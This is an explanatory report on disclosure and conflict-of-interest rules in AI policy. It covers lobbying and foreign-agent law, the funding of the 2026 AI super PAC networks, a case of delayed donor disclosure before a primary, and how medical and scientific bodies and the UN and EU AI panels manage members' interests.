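The Act sensibly exempts testimony at hearings, published research and formal comments on proposed regulations, since anyone can already read them. It also exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information, so a think tank that Senate staff often consult can give a good deal of private advice without reporting it.

RAND's Jeff Alstott said he had shown congressional staff a plan for licensing advanced AI. Whether the law treats this as lobbying depends on the circumstances. If staff had asked for specific information and he had replied in writing, the replies would not have counted as lobbying contacts. If he had approached the staff himself, the contacts could have counted, but he would still not have been a lobbyist unless lobbying took up a fifth of his time. The time test makes little sense for this kind of work, because a respected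 scientist can change a bill in an afternoon that a junior lobbyist may fail to change in three months.

Placed fellows are outside the Act for a different reason. They work in the offices that others lobby, so a Horizon fellow who helps a senator's office draft an AI bill does not have to report that work as lobbying. Charities that report their lobbying to the IRS may also use the tax definition instead of the Act's, which lets them leave out attempts to influence federal agencies.

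Ads that urge voters to call their representative are not lobbying contacts either, nor are a group's efforts to influence state governments. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the American Innovators Network, which is backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed AI safety bills in New York and Illinois. Federal lobbying reports would not cover that work, although each state has its own lobbying rules.

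### When AI policy work counts as foreign lobbying

The Foreign Agents Registration Act dates from 1938, when Congress was worried about Nazi propaganda. It applies to anyone who does political work in the United States at the order, request, direction or control of a "foreign principal", a term that includes foreign governments as well as companies, charities and individuals based abroad. The Act requires much more disclosure than the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Agents must register with the Justice Department, describe their relationship with the foreign principal, and report their activities, income and spending every six months.

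In November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who was about to become chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. Cruz questioned whether the group should have registered as a foreign agent because of its work on US policy.

A senator's letter does not establish that anyone broke the law. The Act applies only when someone does political work in the United States for a principal abroad, so being foreign is not enough to trigger it. An employee in Washington who pressed Congress to pass a bill at the centre's request might be covered, even if no government was involved. Publishing a paper in Britain that American officials later read would not normally be covered. The Act also exempts people who register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead, unless a foreign government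 or political party is the main beneficiary. Genuine academic and scientific work is exempt too, as long as it does not become political.

The law would apply equally to a European company that paid an American consultant to argue against AI rules. Criminal charges are unlikely in either case, because in February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to reserve them for conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments.

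### The European Union names large contributors

The EU's Transparency Register reveals more about who funds advocacy groups. Organisations that want to meet a European commissioner or obtain lobbyists' passes to the European Parliament generally have to join it. Under rules in force since 2021, groups that do not represent commercial interests, including most charities and think tanks, must publish their total budget and main types of funding. They must also name anyone who contributes more than €10,000 and more than 10 per cent of the budget, and state the amount.

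A think tank with a budget of €2 million must name every contributor who gives more than €200,000. Unlike the US rule, this one applies whether or not the contributor has anything to do with the lobbying, so a foundation that supplies 60 per cent of a think tank's money would have to be named.

Because the threshold is a percentage, the rule exposes dependence on one donor but can miss large gifts to large institutions. An organisation like RAND would not have to name Good Ventures, whose grants came to only about 4 per cent of RAND's income. A group funded by ten equal gifts would not have to name any of its donors. Even when a group does name a contributor, that contributor may be a donor-advised fund or another intermediary rather than the original donor.

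Companies that lobby for their own interests publish an estimate of what they spend on EU lobbying, while charities mainly reveal their largest donors. Readers can compare the estimates for OpenAI and Google, but they can't make the same comparison for charities. The disclosures suit each type of organisation, since Google clearly funds its own lobbying and a charity's funders may be less obvious.

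### Two networks in the 2026 elections

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups before the November 2026 elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to an independent tracker cited in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

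Most of this spending came from two networks, each with one super PAC that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Both accept some rules, so they differ less over policy than these positions suggest, but they differ a good deal in what they disclose.

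| Group | Legal form | Does it name its donors? | Money it has announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and its two affiliates | Super PACs | Yes | Over $140 million raised by April 2026 |
| Build American AI, which Leading the Future helps to fund | 501(c)(4) | No | $10 million campaign against state AI laws, run with Leading the Future |
| Public First and its two affiliates | Super PACs | Yes, but much of their money comes from Public First Action | Included in the total below |
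| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) | No, though Anthropic has announced its own gifts | Over $80 million raised by the end of June 2026 |
| Innovation Council Action | 501(c)(4) | No | Plans to spend $100 million |

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First Action, the parent of the Public First super PACs. In April 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million of the money Public First Action had passed to super PACs came from unnamed donors. The super PACs' filings showed the $5.5 million arriving from Public First Action. Its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, whose gift could not be used to influence federal elections, so the money must have come from someone else.

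Later filings show that Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, its Democratic affiliate, between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. That brought the network's election money from undisclosed donors to about $15 million by the end of June, not counting any that went through outside groups.

Some supporters gave to the super PACs directly, so their names are on record. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million in May. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page from the same tracker that Stan used, lists five other Anthropic employees who gave in June, including Peter Lofgren with $999,900 and Jan Leike with $400,000. The six gifts total about $3.15 million. The tracker groups them under "Anthropic PBC", the employer that the donors reported, so a reader could easily mistake them for company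 donations.

Public First Action announced its $80 million total on 30 June, in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic had given $20 million of it by then, and about $60 million had come from others. Carson has described those other donors only in general terms, saying in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that they included employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X.

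Some of those employees may have wanted to avoid trouble at work, and the US Constitution partly protects donors' privacy. But these reasons justify secrecy better for small gifts than for gifts of hundreds of thousands of dollars that pay for election advertising. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 openly, told Transformer that the network's use of a 501(c)(4) "seems pretty standard". It is standard in Washington, but that is an awkward defence for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue.

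### Anthropic's restricted gifts

Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million for Public First Action on 12 February, describing it as a group that would support public education and work with politicians from both parties. The announcement did not mention any restriction on election spending, and reporters assumed there was none. Bloomberg Government's story that day was headlined *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

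Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction two months later. Transformer had asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the federal ban on political contributions by government contractors, and a spokesperson replied that Anthropic had barred the use of its money to influence federal elections. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the earlier reports, which had made the network look like a stronger rival to Leading the Future than it was. There is no evidence that they planned this, but both benefited from the mistake and either could easily have corrected it.

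When Anthropic (2026) gave Public First Action another $20 million in July, it said the group may not use either gift to influence the election of a candidate for federal, state or local office.

The restriction on Anthropic's gift matters less than it first appears because the gift can free other money for elections. If Public First Action had planned to spend $10 million from other donors on public education, it could use Anthropic's gift for that and spend the $10 million on elections instead. Citation Needed's list of transfers shows that Public First Action sent $5.5 million to its super PACs between 17 and 24 February, within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement. Texas and North Carolina were about to hold primaries in which the network was active, which could also explain the timing.

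The other reason comes from tax law. A 501(c)(4)'s election work must stay secondary, which lawyers have typically taken to mean less than half of its spending. On that reading, each dollar Public First Action spends on education lets it spend almost a dollar on elections. Anthropic's $40 million could therefore allow the group to spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections, though it may choose to stay well below half to be safe.

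The boundary between education and electioneering is also vague. Public First Action ran an ad saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Because the ad did not tell anyone how to vote, the IRS might not count it as election activity. Transformer did not establish whether Anthropic's money paid for it.

### What Leading the Future discloses

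Leading the Future is easier to check because its donors give directly to the super PAC. Its filings show that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each in 2025, according to Gizmodo. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, and the investor Ron Conway also gave to the network.

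The filings also showed that an expected donation never arrived. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it told the New York Times to expect the second half by the end of March. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the money did not come in either of the next two quarters. In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the super PAC had become a distraction for them. Without reports that named its donors, Leading the Future could have kept counting the second $25 million. Nobody outside Public First Action can check its $80 million in the same way.

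Leading the Future names its donors but is not fully transparent. Perplexity, an AI company with government contracts, could not legally give to it, but a technically separate company called Perplex AI gave $100,000. Super PACs must also report whom they pay, and the network's affiliates appear to have done this badly. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats, were hiding their real suppliers behind shell companies. Each had sent more than 90 per cent of its spending, over $10 million in total, to two Delaware corporations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Both corporations had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. By late October the sum had passed $30 million, according to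 Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept.

Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* argues that committees in this position must name the suppliers who do the work. A complaint is only an allegation, but two new companies with no office are unlikely to have produced advertisements, polls and mailings by themselves. Voters probably care more about who gave the money than who made the advertisements, but the missing names could matter if, for instance, a consultant was also working for an AI company or a candidate.

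By November, Leading the Future had just over $20 million left. It had spent most of its general election money on safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

### Does OpenAI stand behind Leading the Future?

The Brockmans' $25 million raised the question of whether they were giving on OpenAI's behalf. On 1 June, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had never donated to a super PAC and that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity. It also said that it did not direct Leading the Future or have any insight into its operations.

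Less than a month earlier, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had given Transformer a different account, texting that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt directly with Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, the two men who run Leading the Future. Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had picked Vlasto for the job. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked.

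Leading the Future says that OpenAI has never funded it, its affiliates or Build American AI. OpenAI says that neither the company nor the Brockmans have donated to Build American AI. It also says that Lehane gave advice while others were setting up the super PAC but has no role now.

Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman, whose money reached Build American AI through Leading the Future. That would reconcile most of the statements about funding, but it would not explain why he called the funders "corporate" and said they had influence. A person in his position should know who his funders are, but he also said he did not deal with them directly.

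The law can settle only part of this dispute. The super PACs' filings should show any donation from OpenAI, and the donors they report are the Brockmans. But no public filing would show whether OpenAI had given to Build American AI.

Policy changes are weaker evidence that OpenAI may have influenced both groups. Build American AI endorsed a strict AI safety bill in Illinois after OpenAI did. Leading the Future also came to support New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law that OpenAI had praised, despite spending millions against Alex Bores, one of the law's authors. But New York's governor had weakened the RAISE Act before signing it, and CNBC reported that this was why Leading the Future could support the law and still oppose Bores. Andreessen Horowitz, which gave more than the Brockmans, remained hostile to state AI laws.

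OpenAI employees were among those who used the filings. They pressed Lehane about Leading the Future at a tense meeting in May, and in July a group of them said they would give more than $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that favours strict AI rules. That group claims pressure from inside and outside OpenAI led Brockman to stop giving. His message to staff is consistent with this, though he did not give pressure as the reason.

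### The groups that reveal least

Build American AI admitted in June that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts on X that pretended to belong to ordinary people. Investigators had already exposed the accounts, which disclosure rules had not brought to light. Build American AI almost certainly has donors besides Leading the Future, according to Transformer, but it has not named them.

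Innovation Council Action, which supports the Trump administration's approach to AI, is similarly opaque. Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff to Trump, leads it, and David Sacks backs it. The group planned to score members of Congress on their support for the president's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

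As of April, Public First Action was the only one of these three 501(c)(4)s sending money to super PACs. Its secrecy is more serious in one respect, because the super PACs would have had to name its donors if those donors had given to them directly. But the other two groups reveal no more about their donors, and a campaign that shapes voters' views of AI laws can matter as much as one that names a candidate.

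### How $2 million stayed hidden until after a primary

Public First Action has also sent money through the Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC outside its own network that works to elect Latino candidates. The fund reported spending $1 million on advertisements for Manny Rutinel and $1 million on ones against his opponent, Shannon Bird, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Colorado. Rutinel, a state legislator who had sponsored Colorado's AI Act and a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, won the primary on 30 June 2026. The day after the vote, Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* revealed that Public First Action had given the fund $2 million.

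No single rule kept the source hidden. PaidForPolitics' *Late money* explains the deadlines for reporting advertisements, which are much shorter than those for donors.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the rules allowed or required |
|---|---|---|
| Before the vote; exact date not public | Public First Action gives the Latino Victory Fund $2 million | A 501(c)(4) may give a super PAC any amount and keep its own donors private |
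| 9 June | The first advertisements for Rutinel appear | The super PAC must report spending of $10,000 or more within 48 hours, but not who funded it |
| 16 June | More advertisements appear | In the last 20 days, it must report spending of $1,000 or more within 24 hours, again without naming donors |
| 18 to 20 June | The last regular reports before the primary fall due | Quarterly filers report donations up to 10 June; monthly filers report only those up to 31 May |
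| 30 June | Rutinel wins | Nothing requires the super PAC to name a recent donor before the vote |
| 1 July | Transformer reveals the $2 million and Public First Action confirms it | No rule required this |
| 15 or 20 July | The Latino Victory Fund's next report is due | It must name Public First Action, but not the people who funded Public First Action |

The reports due within 24 or 48 hours quickly show voters how a group spends its money, but not who gave it. America PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), a filing by an unrelated group, has fields for the supplier, the amount, the purpose, and the candidate whom the spending supports or opposes, but none for donors, who appear only in the regular reports. VPAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), another unrelated filing, gives the deadlines for those reports as 15 July for groups that report quarterly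 and 20 July for those that report monthly. On either schedule, a gift that arrived after 10 June would not appear in a regular report until after the primary.

Colorado also mails every voter a ballot about three weeks before polling day. Some people would have voted within days of seeing the first advertisements, so even a report a week before the primary would have come too late for them.

Public First Action's spokesperson said that the group had not paid for any particular advertisement and that the Latino Victory Fund had chosen which ones to run. The fund had endorsed Rutinel in October 2025, long before the advertisements appeared, so its support was genuine. The fund may also have been better at reaching voters in a district that is 40 per cent Latino. But the $2 million matches what the fund reported spending on the race, so it is hard to believe that it would have run the same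 campaign without Public First Action.

The network may have had a political reason for using another group's name. The New York Times had reported that House Majority PAC, the Democrats' main super PAC for House elections, had discouraged the leading AI groups from spending in this race. Earlier in the year, Public First had supported Scott Wiener's House campaign through another super PAC, and the public learned of it well before election day. The Rutinel transfer was therefore a choice, because the network had already shown that it could work through a partner openly.

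Voters had other signs that people in AI supported Rutinel. Employees of AI companies had given his campaign more than $250,000, including over $160,000 from Anthropic's staff. You Can Push Back, a group funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen that had also supported Bores, spent more than $976,000. Someone who read the campaign filings closely could have guessed at the connection, but few voters read them.

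The advertisements would not have helped, because they were about immigration, drug prices and voting rights. AI groups of both kinds normally advertise on such issues. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another advertisement promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Even a voter who knew who had paid for either advertisement would have had to work out why an AI group cared about the race.

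Transformer concluded that the Rutinel arrangement was legal. Federal law does prohibit giving money in someone else's name, and watchdogs sometimes accuse nonprofits of helping donors do it. In November 2026, CREW's *FEC should investigate Alaska nonprofit and super PAC’s apparent straw donor scheme* made that accusation against a newly formed nonprofit linked to millions of dollars in Alaska's Senate race. Public First Action is easier to defend because it runs its own campaigns and says openly that it made the gift. Showing that it was a straw donor would require evidence that a particular person gave it money to pass on, and the donor and the group are the most likely to have that evidence.

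Supporters of other causes have used the same gap. In Illinois, a group aligned with the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC sent $5.3 million through two super PACs and did not disclose it until after the primary. The gap also occurs before every general election. MAGA Inc. is the pro-Trump super PAC to which the Brockmans gave $25 million in 2025. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers 15 October to 23 November and was filed on 3 December. Anyone who gave to a super PAC in the last 19 days before the November vote could therefore remain unknown for a month after it.

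## How do science and medicine handle conflicts of interest, and do AI's expert bodies match them?

Election law requires groups that receive political money to report where it came from. In medicine, researchers declare their own ties, and in the United States drug and device companies also report what they pay doctors. Expert committees in medicine and climate science also have rules on which members may take part. AI's advisory bodies are newer and have adopted these rules unevenly.

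### What sponsorship does to medical research

Much of the case for the rules comes from comparing studies that a manufacturer paid for with studies that it did not. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, covered 75 papers that made such comparisons. Sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as other studies and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

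Differences in study quality do not explain the gap. Sponsored studies were about as good as others at assigning patients to treatments and following them up, and somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The bias may enter before or after the trial itself, for example when a company tests its drug against a weak rival or leaves a disappointing trial unpublished. Part of the gap could also arise without bias, if companies mainly fund trials of products they already expect to work. On side effects, the review combined only four papers, and the results were inconclusive about whether sponsorship made a difference.

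These percentages do not carry over to AI policy. Nobody has pooled AI policy papers in this way, and doing so would be hard because there is no agreed test of whether a paper on licensing reached the right answer. The sponsors in the Cochrane review also sell the products being studied. A developer that funds a paper against liability rules likewise sells the products those rules would cover, but Coefficient Giving does not. The review still weakens the defence that critics should simply judge the work on its merits, because it found bias even in studies that passed the usual tests of merit.

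Cochrane does not let manufacturers fund its reviews. Since 2020, it has also required at least two-thirds of a review's authors, including the first and last, to have no relevant financial ties.

### What authors declare

Most leading medical journals use a disclosure form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group that includes the editors of JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine. The form begins with support for the paper itself, such as funding, materials or help with writing, and this question goes back to when the authors first planned the work. The other questions cover the past 36 months. They ask about:

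- grants and contracts, royalties, consulting fees, and payments for lectures or expert testimony;
- travel costs, gifts, equipment and patents;
- shares and stock options;
- seats on advisory boards, and leadership roles in societies or advocacy groups, whether paid or unpaid;
- any other financial or non-financial interest.

Payments to the author or the author's institution count, as do ties to nonprofits whose interests the paper could affect. An author who is unsure whether to list something should list it and leave the reader to decide whether it matters.

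Suppose a think tank analyst writes a paper on liability for AI developers. Coefficient Giving paid for the analyst's job two years ago, and the analyst sits unpaid on the board of an AI safety group and still owns shares from an earlier job at OpenAI. All three ties belong on the form. If the analyst had left OpenAI four years ago and sold the shares immediately, the 36-month questions would not cover that job, even though the analyst might still be close friends with former colleagues.

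The form does not ask for amounts, so a $500 lecture fee and a $500,000 consulting contract can look alike. It also relies on authors to answer honestly, and journals have few ways to check.

### Payments that companies report

The US government's Open Payments database lets the public check some of doctors' financial ties to industry. Under a 2010 law, makers of drugs and medical devices must report what they give to doctors and teaching hospitals, including meals, travel, consulting fees, research money and some ownership stakes. The law now also covers nurse practitioners and several other professions. Companies can leave out very small payments unless these add up over the year. Recipients have 45 days to dispute an entry before it appears online, and a company that fails to report faces fines. Companies reported about $12.75 billion for 2023.

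Because the database relies on companies' reports rather than authors' own statements, reporters have used it to find omissions that journals missed. In 2018 ProPublica and the New York Times compared its records with the publications of José Baselga, the chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Companies had reported paying him nearly $3.5 million over about four years, but he had disclosed no industry ties in about 60 per cent of the nearly 180 papers he had published since 2013. Baselga called the omissions unintentional and resigned within days.

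Open Payments does not cover payments to most scientists who are not clinicians, or gifts to patient groups that lobby for a drug.

AI has no equivalent of Open Payments, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not have to publish a list of the outside researchers they pay. A law that copied it would satisfy critics of corporate influence more than critics of AI safety philanthropy. It would require disclosure of a consulting fee from Meta, but not of a grant from Good Ventures or a salary at a nonprofit whose donors own Anthropic shares, because neither payment comes from a developer.

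### Three ways to run an expert committee

A journal can print a disclosure and let readers judge how much it matters, but a committee that issues advice also has to decide who may take part. Three international bodies make that decision differently.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, is the most open. Anyone can look up an expert's declaration in its online list. People who work for a drug company or own shares in one cannot sit on the agency's committees, though it can still hear them as witnesses. Many past ties restrict an expert for three years. Before a meeting, staff compare the declarations with the agenda and can keep a member out of a discussion or vote.

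The World Health Organization (WHO) asks its experts to declare their interests before a meeting, on a form that covers the previous four years for most kinds of payment. WHO staff decide whether each expert may take part fully, partly or not at all. The other participants hear a summary of the declared interests, which normally also goes into the report. For groups that write health guidelines, WHO also publishes the members' names and short biographies in advance so that the public can object.

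WHO's secrecy about its advisers drew suspicion during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Until the emergency was over, WHO withheld the names of the committee members who advised it on declaring the pandemic. In 2010 the BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts behind earlier WHO guidance on flu drugs had taken money from the drugs' manufacturers, and that WHO had not published these ties. An outside review in 2011 found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised the secrecy.

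At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the leaders of each working group check authors' confidential conflict-of-interest forms before appointing them. A standing committee with outside legal members reviews the conflicts of the panel's own leaders and handles difficult cases. Someone whose conflict cannot be resolved is normally not appointed.

The IPCC has some reason to keep disclosures confidential. Its authors are volunteers, and some would probably decline to serve if the public could see their families' investments. Climate reports also affect thousands of companies, so most authors could do little to benefit any one of them. EMA's experts, by contrast, judge individual products that can be worth billions to a single firm. An international panel on advanced AI is closer to EMA in this respect, because few companies build the systems it has to assess.

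### The UN's AI panel

The UN created such a panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years and summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks for governments, but do not recommend policies. The seats are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, so members need another income, and their conflicts of interest are likely to come from whoever provides it.

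The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required candidates for its AI panel to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal ones, and requires members to keep doing so after appointment. But the resolution does not provide for publishing the declarations, assign anyone to review them or mention recusal. It also allows up to two members with the same affiliation, so one developer could in principle have two employees on the panel.

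The gaps came from a political compromise. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. They did agree that the panel should be independent of big technology companies. The IPCC's member states wrote its conflict rules, whereas the AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work out their own procedures and will therefore have a large part in writing the rules that apply to them.

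Oweke points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for big US technology companies. The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* identify the employers as Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. By employment alone, the panel would easily pass Cochrane's two-thirds test. But biographies are a poor substitute for declarations because they leave out shares, consulting work and research grants, so a professor with a large Google grant could appear to have no company ties.

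Another member, Andrei Neznamov, works for Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank that develops AI models. Ukraine abstained when the General Assembly appointed the panel, and its representative raised a possible conflict of interest over the Russian nominee. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, he said that "based on available information" the nominee's roles included managing a leading state-owned bank. Neznamov's UN biography describes a narrower job, managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank. Ukraine had reasons to object to any Russian nominee, but Neznamov does work for Sberbank, and a published declaration would have shown other governments what his job was.

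### The July critique

The panel published its first report in July 2026. On 8 July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argued that the panel had not shown that it was independent. The panel's report lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but it doesn't give the amounts, separate money from help in kind, or include any conditions on the gifts. It also contains no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this was evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

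The case for fuller funding disclosure is strong. The General Assembly's resolution calls for voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency", but a list of contributors' names doesn't show how much each one gave. If the Omidyar Network paid for 5 per cent of the panel's work, its role would be minor, but if it paid for 60 per cent, readers would want to know much more about it.

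Tucker and colleagues also observed that the report gives more space to advanced AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, and that these priorities match the research of some of the panel's best-known members. This is a complaint about balance rather than conflicts of interest. They wanted the panel to explain how it had ranked its topics, which would help readers regardless of which risks they consider most urgent.

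Their worry about governments is less well founded. They thought it unclear whether states could filter the panel's findings, as governments do when they approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. The United Nations' *FAQ* had stated before the report came out that the findings were not subject to UN review or approval. The staff who help edit the panel's reports also answer to the panel, not to the UN, on content.

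The critique is a good example of disclosure. It includes a note at the end that Virginia Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that had proposed the panel. The editors of Tech Policy Press, which published the critique, added that the outlet had received grants from the Omidyar Network, the panel's only private donor.

### The Byline Times investigation and the members' side

On 25 September the British news site Byline Times published its own investigation. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing.

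Any panel of 40 working AI experts is bound to have some conflicts of interest. That headline doesn't show whether the UN was acknowledging conflicts it had already identified and managed or admitting that it had missed them. Missing them would be much more serious.

*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), an account from November, supports the milder reading. Kahl writes that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards, including recusal, where necessary. If so, the UN did more than the panel's founding resolution required, and the panel has had more protection than its critics could see. The UN could show this by publishing a list of recusals, even if it kept the declarations private.

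The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that the panel's members serve in a personal capacity, had full discretion over the report's content, and have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The promise is useful, especially for members whose governments might otherwise pressure them, but it doesn't address members' own interests. A member who works for Meta could refuse every instruction from the company and still gain if its shares rose.

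Some ties between the panel's co-chairs and AI donors have long been public. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, launched the safety research nonprofit LawZero in 2025 with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, which had once funded OpenAI. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, co-founded the news site Rappler, in which the Omidyar Network invested in 2015 before giving up its stake in 2018.

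Neither tie is a reason to exclude a co-chair. LawZero's funding does not give Bengio a share in Anthropic's profits, and he has long been a prominent critic of the race between AI companies. The Omidyar Network left Rappler eight years before the panel first met. The LawZero tie is the stronger of the two because LawZero may ask its donors for money again, so that tie belongs in a public declaration.

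### The European Union's stricter panel

The EU has its own scientific panel, which advises on enforcing the AI Act. The European Commission announced the panel's 60 experts in June 2026. The panel's conflict-of-interest rules are much closer to EMA's than to the IPCC's.

*Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025), from Springlex's copy of the regulation that set up the panel, bars experts from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Experts must declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant ties of close relatives, and update the declaration when their circumstances change. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees advanced AI, can dismiss an expert who breaks these rules. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu,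 explains that the office must also have procedures to manage conflicts actively. The Commission publishes the experts' declarations alongside their biographies.

| Body | Who sees the declarations | Who can restrict or exclude a member |
|---|---|---|
| EMA | Anyone | Agency staff |
| WHO | WHO staff; other participants and readers get a summary | WHO staff |
| IPCC | The panel's leaders and its conflict-of-interest committee | The same people |
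| EU panel on AI | Anyone | The AI Office |
| UN panel on AI | The UN, during nomination and afterwards | The founding resolution assigns nobody |

Bengio sits on both the UN and EU AI panels, according to Kahl, so the public can read his interests, but only in the declaration he made for the EU. At least for Bengio, whom the UN panel's members elected as co-chair, this undermines the argument that publication would drive away the best scientists.

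If the UN panel adopted the EU's ban on company employees, it would almost certainly lose its four members from US technology companies, one of whom is an Ethiopian scientist who runs a Microsoft research lab in Kenya. The panel has to represent every region, and in some countries a large foreign company may employ many of the leading specialists. A global panel could reasonably admit these specialists but keep them from working on passages that concern their employers, provided somebody had the authority to enforce this.

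The ban does not cover philanthropic money either. An expert whose whole salary came from Coefficient Giving could sit on the EU panel after declaring it. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, used to run a Cambridge research centre that Jaan Tallinn co-founded. The ban is based on the view that companies are the main threat to independence, which is sensible for a panel that helps to police them. Experts only have to disclose their other interests.

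### One expert on several bodies

Each of these panels examines its members' ties for its own purposes. Bengio's career shows how much these separate reviews can miss. Besides his roles on the two panels, he chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI that the British government commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley summit.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out principles for that review, including that the reports should be transparent about contributors' interests. They gave the chair the final word on the scope, the writers and the text, but did not include a form for declaring interests, a reviewer to check the declarations or a rule on recusal.

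In April 2025 the British government announced that it would award a £720,000 contract without competition to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, citing Mila's "unique relationship" with the report's chair. Mila was a practical choice because the report needed staff who answered to the chair, and Mila could employ them. Officials prepared a conflicts assessment, as the law required. When a member of the House of Lords asked to see the assessment or a summary of it, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that it existed.

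That July Bengio also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. The fund later awarded LawZero up to £697,756 over 21 months for a project he leads. In October 2026 the government told the Lords that the board had no role in choosing grants, which removes the most obvious problem. But it did not answer when asked which interests board members had declared and whether anyone had recused themselves. Kahl adds that advisers can influence a fund by shaping its priorities, and that the first call for proposals came out on the day the government announced the board. It is not public whether the board helped write the call.

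Kahl's argument is about institutions that check one decision at a time. A procurement official looks at the contract and a grant panel looks at the application, and neither has to consider how a person's roles fit together. The medical editors' form avoids part of this problem because it covers a person's roles rather than a single decision. Whenever Bengio published a paper, it would list Mila, LawZero, the Alignment Project and both panels together. Kahl makes no accusation against Bengio, and the government had openly announced the LawZero project.

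### Undisclosed ties in AI research

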